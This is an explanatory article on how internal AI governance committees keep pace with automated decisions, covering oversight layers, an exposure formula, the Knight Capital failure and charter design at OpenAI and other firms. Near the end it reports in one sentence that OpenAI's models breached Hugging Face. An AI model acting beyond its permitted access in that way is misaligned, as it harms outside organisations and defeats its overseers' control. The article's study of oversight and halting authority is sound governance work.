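# How internal AI governance committees keep pace with automated decisions

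## What AI governance committees do and why they fall behind

An AI governance committee is a standing group inside an organisation that reviews, approves or stops uses of AI, or advises the people who do. Companies and public bodies set them up when software starts to make decisions that staff used to make, such as whether to pay a claim, block a card payment or pass a job application on to a recruiter. Members usually include lawyers, compliance officers, engineers, security staff and business managers. In TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?*, Zahra Timsah, whose company I-Gentic AI sells governance software, says these committees set limits for AI systems, approve or reject high-risk deployments, require written risk assessments and name a person who is accountable for each system.

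A committee does this work in scheduled meetings. Members read papers, discuss them, and make decisions. Between meetings, the systems keep running and their developers keep changing them.

### The layers of oversight

Oversight in a large organisation usually has four layers. The first is the system's owner, a manager who answers for its results and watches it from day to day. The second is a review team, often a lawyer, a security specialist and a data scientist, who examine each proposed use and prepare the case for a decision. The third is an executive committee of senior managers, responsible for AI or for risk in general, which writes the policy and decides the cases that the review team finds too dangerous or too unclear to settle alone. The fourth is a committee of the board of directors, which checks whether the managers have the risk under control but does not run the company itself.

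Authority passes down through these layers. Warnings move up through them along a fixed route, called the escalation path, to reach someone with the authority to act. Each layer on the path can delay a warning.

Not every organisation has all four. TechTarget reports that Zapier, which makes automation software, chose not to have a separate committee and gave the work to its leadership, IT, legal and talent teams. Some committees can only advise, while the one at BlackLine, an accounting software company, can halt a deployment.

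Auditors often sort the same people by a second scheme, the "three lines" model. The first line takes the risk and consists of the owner and the staff who operate the system. The second line, mainly risk, compliance and legal staff, sets rules for the first line and checks that it follows them. The third line is the internal auditors, who are independent of the other two, examine the work of both and report to the board. An executive committee tends to span the first and second lines because it includes both managers who want a system and managers who worry about it.

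The three lines model keeps reviewers independent by separating them from daily operations, so they learn of faults later. An operator in the first line can see a fault while it happens. A compliance officer in the second line may see it in a monthly report, and an auditor in the third may find it in a review a year later. This delay becomes a problem when only the second line, or only the executive committee, may stop a system that only the first line is watching.

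### Three speeds

People who complain that governance is too slow often run three different speeds together. An invented example helps to keep them apart. An online shop has an AI system that accepts or refuses refund requests. The system decides 1,000 requests an hour, its developers change it twice a week, and the supplier replaces the underlying model every four months. The shop's AI governance committee meets once a month. (All these figures are examples.)

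Single decisions are the fastest, at milliseconds to minutes each. The refund system makes about 720,000 of them between two monthly meetings. No committee could review them all, and none tries to, but they also happen too fast for the committee to intervene. If the system starts paying fraudulent claims the day after a meeting, the members may not hear of it until four weeks later, and the exposure, meaning the harm done before anyone stops the fault, keeps growing. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked at Coinbase and Twilio, describes the same mismatch between fraud detectors, which flag a threat in milliseconds, and human compliance approval, which takes days. In computer security, any meeting can be too slow. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites security firms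 that timed individual steps of an intrusion at 27 and 22 seconds, too short for a person to notice an alert, judge it and cut off access. Those are the speeds of attackers, though, and a company's own faulty system may do its damage more slowly.

Developers change a system every few hours or days. They might rewrite an instruction, raise the amount the system can refund without human approval, or connect a new data source, and any of these changes may affect every later decision. The refund system goes through eight or nine changes between meetings. The committee can't approve changes that quickly, so either the changes wait in a queue or the developers go ahead without permission.

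State of AI, a website on AI in business, summarises a 2026 case study by researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research of a regulated financial institution they call FinCo. A low-risk prototype there took six months to clear review by a regional committee that met monthly and a corporate one that met quarterly. The delay came from the meeting schedule and from giving every proposal the same review, and had little to do with the prototype's risk. The study covers one company and drew on 17 leaders. State of AI also reports an EY poll in which 52% of department-level AI initiatives operated without formal approval or oversight. That figure is consistent with the idea that slow approval leads people to bypass the committee, but it does not prove it, since some departments may not have known they needed approval.

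New generations of models arrive over weeks to months, which sounds like a pace that a committee could match. What they outrun is its knowledge. A committee approves a system on the strength of tests, and writes policy on the strength of what such systems can do at the time. When the supplier replaces the model, the refund system may read the shop's unchanged instructions in a new way, and last spring's test results describe a different product. According to State of AI, suppliers release updates every 6 to 12 weeks, while FinCo needed about twelve months to develop a policy. At that rate the suppliers would put out between four and eight updates while the company drafted one document. Members' own expertise ages too. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of 594 directors of US public companies said that their boards needed stronger AI skills to oversee effectively.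 (PwC sells advice to boards.)

If the shop's committee met weekly instead of monthly, a change would wait at most seven days for review, which is a real gain. But the refund system would still make 168,000 decisions between meetings.

### How common committees are, and how often they meet

Most figures on committees come from firms that sell governance audits, advice or software, and these firms gain when readers conclude that governance is inadequate. Their samples also differ too much for a direct comparison.

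Surveys differ on how many companies have management committees for AI. Fortune (2025) reports a survey of 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies by Sedgwick, an insurance claims administrator and risk services company. Seventy per cent said their company had an AI risk committee and 41% said it had a dedicated governance team, but only 14% said they were fully ready to deploy AI. State of AI reports that in a 2025 poll of more than 1,800 executives by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, 55% had an AI oversight committee. The difference may be partly because the companies in Sedgwick's sample were very large.

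The evidence on boards is better because EY, which sells audit and consulting services, reads company filings instead of asking for opinions. Niemann (2025), who leads EY's forum for audit committees, found that about 40% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed assigning AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The sample was 80 companies (Morrison, 2025, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*), so 40% is about 32 boards. The number of S&P 500 companies with such a committee more than tripled in 2025, according to EY's analysis in the *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). These disclosures are voluntary, so a company that discloses nothing may still have a committee, and part of the increase may come from more companies reporting committees they already had.

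Few boards created a new committee to oversee AI. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards had a technology committee, up from 15% in 2022. Most companies had expanded the responsibilities of an existing committee, usually audit. Most US boards have only three or four committees, according to The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, so AI tends to be added to an agenda that was already full.

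The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) is a US membership body that also sells training to directors. Among the 146 respondents to its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 62% had set aside time for AI at a full board meeting and 49% in a committee. Only 27% had written AI into a committee's charter, and 6% had established metrics for management's reports on AI. The lack of metrics may matter most, because directors without them depend on what managers choose to tell them, however often they meet.

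A Deloitte survey of boards in January and February 2025 received 695 responses. AI was on the agenda at every meeting for 17%, twice a year for 33%, once a year for 19%, and not yet at all for 31%. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a survey of 772 directors and executives run with BoardProspects, put the share discussing it at every meeting at 26% in the last quarter of 2025. Because the samples differ, the comparison only suggests that the share rose. Protiviti also found that 63% of organisations with high returns on AI discuss it at every board meeting, against 13% of those with low returns, and recommends discussing it at every meeting on that basis. But high returns could as easily lead to more discussion, since a board whose AI projects earn money has more to discuss. In a smaller Deloitte survey of company secretaries and in-house lawyers,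 with 56 responses on this question, no large company discussed AI at every regular board meeting, and 70% discussed it ad hoc.

Most directors now see AI as a priority, so lack of interest no longer explains why governance falls behind. Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 65% of 132 directors told NACD in June 2026 that AI was among their top five business issues, up from 27% in early 2025. It also cites a survey by Board Intelligence, which sells software for board papers. In that survey, 86% of directors blamed rigid or inconsistent processes for delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the previous six months, and 41% said their board spent at least half its meeting time on past performance.

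Some leaders are more positive about their governance. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries by KPMG, another firm that sells audit and advice. KPMG classed 11% of organisations as turning AI into measurable results at scale. Over 80% of leaders in that group, rating their own organisations, said they had the governance to manage AI risk at scale, including coverage by the board.

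### Who may halt a system

A committee that meets quarterly could still oversee a fast system if someone else had clear authority to stop it. The surveys' evidence is weakest on this point. In the EY poll that State of AI summarises, half of AI governance leaders had full independent authority to halt projects, but that authority may only cover refusing a launch and not switching off a running system at night.

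Schellman, an audit firm that certifies AI management systems, surveyed 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI (O'Bannon, 2026, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*). In Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026), 42% said the chief information officer or head of IT was primarily responsible for buying AI, and 37% said the chief information officer was ultimately accountable when something went wrong. Only 54% reported regularly on AI governance to the board or equivalent executives. Of the organisations testing or using agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, 52% had defined requirements for human oversight and escalation. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also attribute to Schellman the finding that the executive in charge often lacks authority to halt a deployment. Schellman's own summaries of the survey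 cover who buys AI and who is accountable for it, but not who has the authority to halt a deployment.

Even where the authority exists, people often don't know how quickly they could use it. ISACA, a professional association that certifies IT auditors, found that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, according to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*.

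### Three broad answers

Organisations respond to the mismatch by automating part of the oversight, by slowing the automated system down, or by moving authority from the committee to named individuals. Most advocates of one approach borrow from the others.

Engineers and software sellers tend to favour automation. Chandel's team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, and every new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review. He proposes writing the rules as code, so that software blocks a deployment that breaks a country's rules or immediately quarantines a suspicious transaction. A reader objected in a comment below his article that those who govern must be separate from what they govern, and that legal judgement depends on context that code cannot hold. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, that he meant routine compliance,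 and that in a high-stakes case the system should halt and call a person. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi go further with a design for a gateway that would permit, modify, block or escalate each AI interaction within a tenth of a second, but they have not yet tested it in use. Zapier, whose business is automation, surveyed 200 enterprise executives and practitioners for *The future of AI governance in 2026*, and 94% agreed that governance must move from policies and approvals to a continuously operating system.

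Auditors and security officers argue more often for slowing the system down. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) promotes a four-tier framework for deciding when an agent needs human review before it acts. Jill Knesek, BlackLine's chief information security officer, told TechTarget that customer trust takes priority over speed to market. In the EY poll, 85% of respondents put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting before launch, which suggests that hers is a minority view. The law firm A&O Shearman counts moving too slowly among the biggest risks a company runs. Schellman disputes that good governance slows companies down, reporting that 78% of organisations with mature governance had agents in production, against 22% of those still developing theirs. However, larger and richer organisations may well be more likely to have both mature governance and agents in production.

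A former chairman of the Space Force Association argues most plainly for the third answer in Entrepreneur's *What Chairing the Space Force Association Taught Me About AI Governance*. He says consensus takes time in proportion to the number of people in the room, however urgent the decision. He would have the committee set limits in advance and let one named owner per system decide everything within them, with a fast escalation path for the rest. Before a launch, he asks who decided to ship the system, who can pull it back and who answers for it if it fails, and he expects one name for each. FinCo went part of the way by delegating authority to its regional committee and keeping the corporate committee for high-risk cases. State of AI reports that decisions then came 50% faster. Schellman argues that relying on one person can be dangerous. If the same executive decides to adopt a system and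 is liable for it, the firm says, that executive's risk assessment becomes harder to trust and escalation slows down.

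## Measuring how much harm is done before anyone can act

A committee can't tell whether it is too slow until it knows what a delay costs. An organisation can estimate its exposure by multiplying four numbers:

exposure = decisions per hour × share that are wrong × harm per wrong decision × response time in hours

The first three numbers together give the harm per hour. The fourth is response time, measured from when a fault starts to when it stops, and it is the one that oversight can change once a fault has begun.

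Suppose the online shop from the earlier example has grown, and its refund system now makes 7,200 decisions an hour, or two a second. (The shop's figures are all invented.) After a bad update, 0.5% of the decisions are wrong, so the system pays 36 refunds an hour that it should have refused. At £40 each, these refunds cost the shop £1,440 an hour.

The same fault costs the shop about £4 if an automatic control stops the system after 10 seconds, and £720 if an employee notices the problem and switches the system off after 30 minutes. If only the monthly committee is allowed to stop the system, the fault continues for an average of 15 days until the next meeting and costs £518,400.

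The £4 is harder to achieve than it looks. The system makes 20 decisions in 10 seconds, and about nine times in ten none of them will be wrong, so a monitor that counts bad refunds would have nothing to detect. Even after 30 minutes, there would be only 18 bad refunds among 3,600 decisions. To stop this fault within seconds, the shop would need a control that doesn't depend on counting errors, such as a rule that blocks any refund larger than the price the customer paid.

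### The four parts of response time

Response time has four parts. Detecting runs from the start of the fault until a person notices it or a monitor flags it. Reporting then runs until the warning reaches someone with authority to stop the system. Deciding runs until that person gives the order, and stopping runs until the system makes its last wrong decision.

A minute costs the shop £24 whichever part it falls in, so it is usually best to shorten the longest part first, unless that part is also by far the most expensive to shorten. The table compares two versions of the shop, one where only the committee may stop the system and one where a duty manager may do so.

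| Part | Only the committee may stop it | Loss | A duty manager may stop it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 6 hours | £8,640 | 6 hours | £8,640 |
| Reporting | 2 hours | £2,880 | 2 hours | £2,880 |
| Deciding | 15 days | £518,400 | 10 minutes | £240 |
| Stopping | 5 minutes | £120 | 5 minutes | £120 |
| Total | | £530,040 | | £11,880 |

In the first version, a better monitor that halved the detection time would save £4,320, less than 1% of the loss. Letting the duty manager decide would save £518,160 and might require only a page of written authority. After that change, detection time would account for nearly three quarters of the remaining loss, and the same monitor would cut the total by more than a third. A company therefore does better to settle who may stop the system before it buys monitoring software.

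Detecting incidents seems to be a weak point for AI services. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 for cloud services built on generative AI (models that produce text or images). Customers and engineers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors on the AI services were also less accurate, as 11.0% of the incidents they reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

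One of these monitors raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. A monitor like that would miss the refund fault, because the faulty system answers every request and no call fails. Lowering the threshold would not help, and Chen and colleagues warn that more sensitive monitors can produce more false alarms, which take engineers away from real faults.

Good detection can also shorten the later parts of the response. Microsoft's engineers fixed incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the alert often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Alerts also tended to identify the service at fault, so fewer of them went to the wrong team. The AI incidents still took about 70% longer to fix on average than incidents in other services. However, nearly half of the AI services were in development or preview, and Microsoft's monitoring may well have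 improved since.

Response time ends when the harm stops, which can be long before anyone fixes the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents at Microsoft, but engineers ended only 7.6% of them by changing code. They often did something quicker, such as rolling back to an earlier version.

Sometimes all four parts together are too slow to prevent the harm. *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), a newsletter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with its trading algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise this and call the bank that cleared its trades. The account is second-hand, from an exchange executive's remarks on a conference panel. The firm would have been just as insolvent if it had noticed after five minutes.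 Only a control that acted within seconds, or one that prevented the employee from switching on the algorithm, could have saved it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula puts a price on each wrong decision, but some harm can't sensibly be priced. The shop can write off £40, but a person who loses a home or a medical treatment because of a wrong decision may never get it back, and that loss would barely show in an average with hundreds of trivial ones. Even an immediate stop comes after the first mistake, so where a single mistake is unacceptable, someone or something has to check the decision before it takes effect.

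The formula also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, so it understates the harm from a late stop when errors lead to more errors. If fraudsters tell their friends that the shop is paying false claims, for example, the number of false claims rises while the fault continues. If the hourly loss doubled every hour, the shop would lose £21,600 in the first four hours, more than half of it in the fourth, compared with £5,760 at the steady rate.

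Faults that nobody detects are the hardest to include, because their response time has no end. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 people and firms in the trading business. Every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. One exchange said it could spot such an algorithm if the algorithm moved prices sharply, but not if it slowly built up a position, which the exchange's staff had heard of happening.

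The refund shop would also miss some of its errors, because customers it wrongly pays won't complain as those it wrongly refuses will. To find the wrong payments, the shop would have to recheck a random sample of refunds. A sample of 200 would contain one wrong payment on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none.

### Starting from a tolerable loss

A committee can also use the formula in reverse. It first decides how much the organisation can afford to lose from one fault, then works out how quickly someone must stop it:

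longest allowable response time in hours = tolerable loss ÷ (decisions per hour × share that are wrong × harm per wrong decision)

If the shop can tolerate a loss of £500, it has about 21 minutes to act. In the week before Christmas, when the system handles four times as many requests, it has about 5 minutes. Nobody will know the true share of wrong decisions while the fault is running, so the committee has to guess it in advance, and should guess high. If 5% of decisions are wrong instead of 0.5%, the shop has about 2 minutes even in an ordinary week.

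The committee can use these answers to decide what kind of control it needs. A duty manager who can be reached by phone may be able to act within 21 minutes. Acting within five minutes probably requires someone who is already watching the screen, and for anything much shorter the stop has to be automatic.

UK financial regulation already contains a limit of this kind. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021* requires banks, insurers and some other firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service. This is the most disruption the service can undergo before clients could suffer intolerable harm or the financial system could be at risk. Firms must express it as a length of time, along with any other relevant measures. Under the guidance, firms should set it with peak demand in mind, for the same reason that the shop needs a shorter limit at Christmas.

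But the FCA's limit mostly concerns services that have gone down, while exposure concerns a system that keeps running and makes mistakes. Limiting one can conflict with limiting the other. When the shop halts its refund system, it stops the wrong payments, but honest customers must wait for their money while the system is off. The FCA's guidance covers part of this conflict, saying that a firm should generally not stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to its clients. A committee that sets a limit on response time should therefore also decide how long the system may stay off and who handles refunds by hand in the meantime.

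The shop should also leave a margin. Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for chemical plants face a similar problem, because the shutdown has to finish before a fault becomes dangerous. According to Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, the usual rule of thumb is that the shutdown should take less than half of the time available, though Dearden regards the 50% as a judgement about how cautious to be. By that rule, the shop should aim to stop an ordinary fault in about 10 minutes rather than 21.

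### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software was ordinary trading code, not AI, but it made decisions far faster than its supervisors could. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US brokers. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

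The fault began in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written new router code for it. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and it did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

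Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still held Power Peg.

Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and these e-mails had none. Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the problem before trading opened at 9:30 and the damage began, which was twice as long as the fault would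 run.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. While processing 212 customer orders, the router completed 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

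Knight first estimated its loss at about $440 million before tax, in a statement of 2 August carried by Mondo Visione as *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing* (2012). In its third-quarter results, reposted by Finextra as *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, it reported trading losses of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million including related costs. Knight had to raise $400 million from investors on 6 August to restore its capital.

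In terms of the formula, the router made about 5.3 million unwanted trades an hour for 45 minutes, at an average cost of about $115 each. The $115 is the total loss divided by the number of trades, so nobody could have known it that morning. The loss did not build up evenly, but it averaged roughly $10 million a minute. If Knight's managers had decided beforehand that they could bear a loss of $10 million, their staff would have had about one minute to stop the router.

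Knight probably spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. The SEC gives no minute-by-minute timeline, but it found that senior staff saw a large volume of positions build up in one account as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedures for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team therefore looked for the cause while the router kept trading, although they could have disconnected it without knowing the cause.

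One of their attempts made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback is often sensible, and Microsoft's engineers used one in 15.2% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but it only helps if the earlier version is safe. The Chicago Fed interviewed another trading firm where a repair to one runaway algorithm introduced the bug that caused a second.

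Little of the harm could be reversed. The New York exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the industry publication The Trade. The $460 million figure leaves out the effect on other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some people bought or sold at prices they would not otherwise have got.

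The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls. The right-hand column of the table shows which part of the response time each control would most likely have shortened.

| Missing control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A second technician to check each installation | Finds the missed server before trading starts |
| Monitoring that includes the 97 e-mails | Shortens detecting, possibly to before the market opens |
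| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Shortens detecting |
| Limits for the whole firm that automatically block new orders | Replaces reporting, deciding and stopping by people |
| Written guidance on when to disconnect a system | Shortens deciding |

The automatic limit would probably have saved the most money once trading had begun. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Those positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Even at a tenth of that speed, the account would have passed its limit within ten seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

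In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to limit the risks of their market access. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls with business and technology staff. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, and they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Three months after the rule took effect, a mistake with test data in another system cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

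## Giving the committee a mandate, members and powers

Knight's technology staff were able to disconnect the faulty router, but they had no guidance on when to do it. An AI governance committee can avoid that problem by writing down its decision rights, meaning who may approve, refuse, stop and restart an AI system. These usually go into a charter, along with the committee's scope and membership rules. Most choices in a charter affect both how fast the committee can act and how free its members are to refuse, and a choice that helps one often harms the other.

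### Scope

The scope determines how much work reaches the committee. If the refund shop's committee had to approve every change, it would review eight or nine at each monthly meeting. If it looked only at changes that could cost the shop more than a set amount, most developers would never have to wait for it.

OpenAI has chosen a narrow scope for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews its frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time). Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It considers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms in other ways. A new model or an update falls under the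 framework if it could plausibly cross a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't already address.

A narrow scope gives product teams a reason to argue that their product falls outside it. OpenAI's advisory group decides unclear cases itself, which protects its independence better than letting the team that wants to launch decide. Someone has to bring the case to the group first, but that probably takes much less time than a full review.

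### Members

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the advisory group's members and chair. The members are leaders from different parts of the company who serve renewable one-year terms. Insiders can work quickly because they already know the models, but they are less independent because the person they advise also appoints them. OpenAI says the one-year terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives, but short terms also let the company's leadership drop a member who objects too often. A longer fixed term would protect that member better.

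The AI company G42 has a smaller committee, called the Frontier AI Governance Board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists its members as the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Four people can meet at short notice, and judging by their titles, none of them runs a product. But the Head of Responsible AI may well report to the Chief Responsible AI Officer, in which case the board has fewer than four independent opinions.

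A committee also depends on the staff who test systems and write its papers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute about such staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. Whoever is right, a committee that lost its testers could keep all its charter powers and still have to rely on the product team's own account of the product.

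### Advice or a binding decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a report on what a model can do and, if the model reaches a danger threshold, another on its safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", meaning it can't block a launch by delaying its advice.

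A launch never has to wait for an advisory committee, but the leadership can ignore the committee's advice. OpenAI gives such advice some extra weight by recording its advisory group's reasoning and letting employees request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Staff may therefore find out if the chief executive disregards a warning.

If the committee's decision is binding, a launch has to wait until the members agree. In the refund shop, a finished change would wait about 15 days on average for the monthly meeting, even if the review took only an hour. One compromise is to make a refusal binding unless a named executive overrules it in writing and sends the reasons to the board. The executive can still act the same day, but can't later claim not to have known about the risk.

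### The Bing tests in India

A company can also bypass a committee whose approval it needs. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. Kevin Roose's June 2024 New York Times article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

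Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first said that the tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He also said that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released in early 2023. After the article appeared, Microsoft said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

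Microsoft has therefore confirmed the main point, that the tests went ahead without review. The claim that the board failed to act afterwards rests on Kokotajlo's second-hand account.

Microsoft ran Bing, so it could release a model to users whether or not the board had met. A committee in that position depends on the product team to ask for approval. The committee is safer if the release software blocks any new version without a recorded approval.

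The case also shows that people may not think of a small test as a release, so a charter should state whether trials on real customers are within its scope. It need not demand a full review for each trial. To use invented figures, if the refund shop tried a faulty update on 1% of requests, the update would make 72 decisions an hour and lose the shop about £14 an hour, compared with £1,440 for a full launch. The shop could reasonably let its developers run such trials under a standing permission. That permission is harder to justify for trials of a frontier model, because a single user may be enough to cause serious harm.

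### Quorum, deputies and decisions between meetings

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. It stops two or three people from deciding for everyone, but it can leave the committee unable to decide in an emergency.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the refund shop's committee has seven members, each with a 60% chance of being free for an urgent call. If the quorum is five, the call reaches it only 42% of the time, and each day of delay while the fault continues costs £34,560. A quorum of three raises the chance to 90%, but the three who answer might all work for the department that owns the system.

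The shop could get the same improvement by naming a deputy for each member. If the deputies are as easy to reach as the members, someone can fill each seat 84% of the time, and the committee reaches its quorum of five 91% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because people tend to be away on the same nights and holidays. The deputies also need full authority to vote, because a deputy who has to phone the absent member first saves no time.

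Some charters require a particular person to be present, such as the head of security. This protects an independent voice, but the committee then can't convene unless that person can be reached. In the shop's case, the chance of convening is at most 60%, or 84% with a deputy.

Committees can also decide between meetings without a call. The members might vote by e-mail, which includes everyone but makes it harder for one member's doubts to influence the others. The charter then needs a rule for what happens if too few reply by the deadline. Alternatively, the chair can act alone and report to the next meeting. This is faster, but it lets the chair avoid members who would object. The committee can limit this risk by allowing the chair to pause a system alone but not to launch one.

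OpenAI's published framework sets no quorum. The chair makes any final decisions needed in the advisory group, so a disagreement among members can't delay the group for long. If a severe risk develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. The framework sets no time limit for this fast track. The refund shop had 21 minutes to keep its loss below £500, and a committee can't check whether it could meet such a limit if its charter requires only urgency.

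### Authority delegated to one person

Giving one person the authority to act removes the need for a quorum. Several AI companies have done this in some form. Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft delegates AI risk management to designated senior executives. NVIDIA describes risk management teams with the authority to intervene but doesn't specify their exact roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or deploy models and oversees the company's safety policy.

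A single person can be asleep or on a plane, so a second person needs the authority to stop the system too. Requiring both to agree makes a timely stop much less likely. Suppose the shop's owner of the refund system and its head of fraud can each be reached within 10 minutes 80% of the time (these figures are also invented). The shop then has a 96% chance of stopping the system in time if either can act alone, but a 64% chance if both must approve.

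The shop should probably require both people to agree before restarting the system. A restart is rarely as urgent as a stop, and the owner, who wants the system back, is badly placed to judge alone whether the fault has gone. This arrangement leads to more unnecessary stops, because the more cautious person always prevails.

Independence depends on who holds the authority. The system's owner knows it best and will usually notice a fault first. The head of fraud knows less about the software but is more independent, because they don't have to explain late refunds to the managing director.

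### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's advisory group sits below the leadership, which sits below the board of directors. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. If necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board uses this power after a decision is made, so a launch isn't delayed. But a reversal might come too late if a model has already caused harm or users have already learned to misuse it.

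Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, describes a stronger power. It says the Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the right to halt a model's release. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and its members may not consider shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this makes it much more independent than the advisory group. A charter should state whether a board committee has the right to approve a decision before release or the power to reverse it afterwards.

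OpenAI has separate oversight for Europe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company meets new laws. Under this framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. Day-to-day deployment decisions still follow the *Preparedness Framework*.

These arrangements may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after its models breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still gives both bodies a role. Staff may review their safety conclusions with the advisory group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

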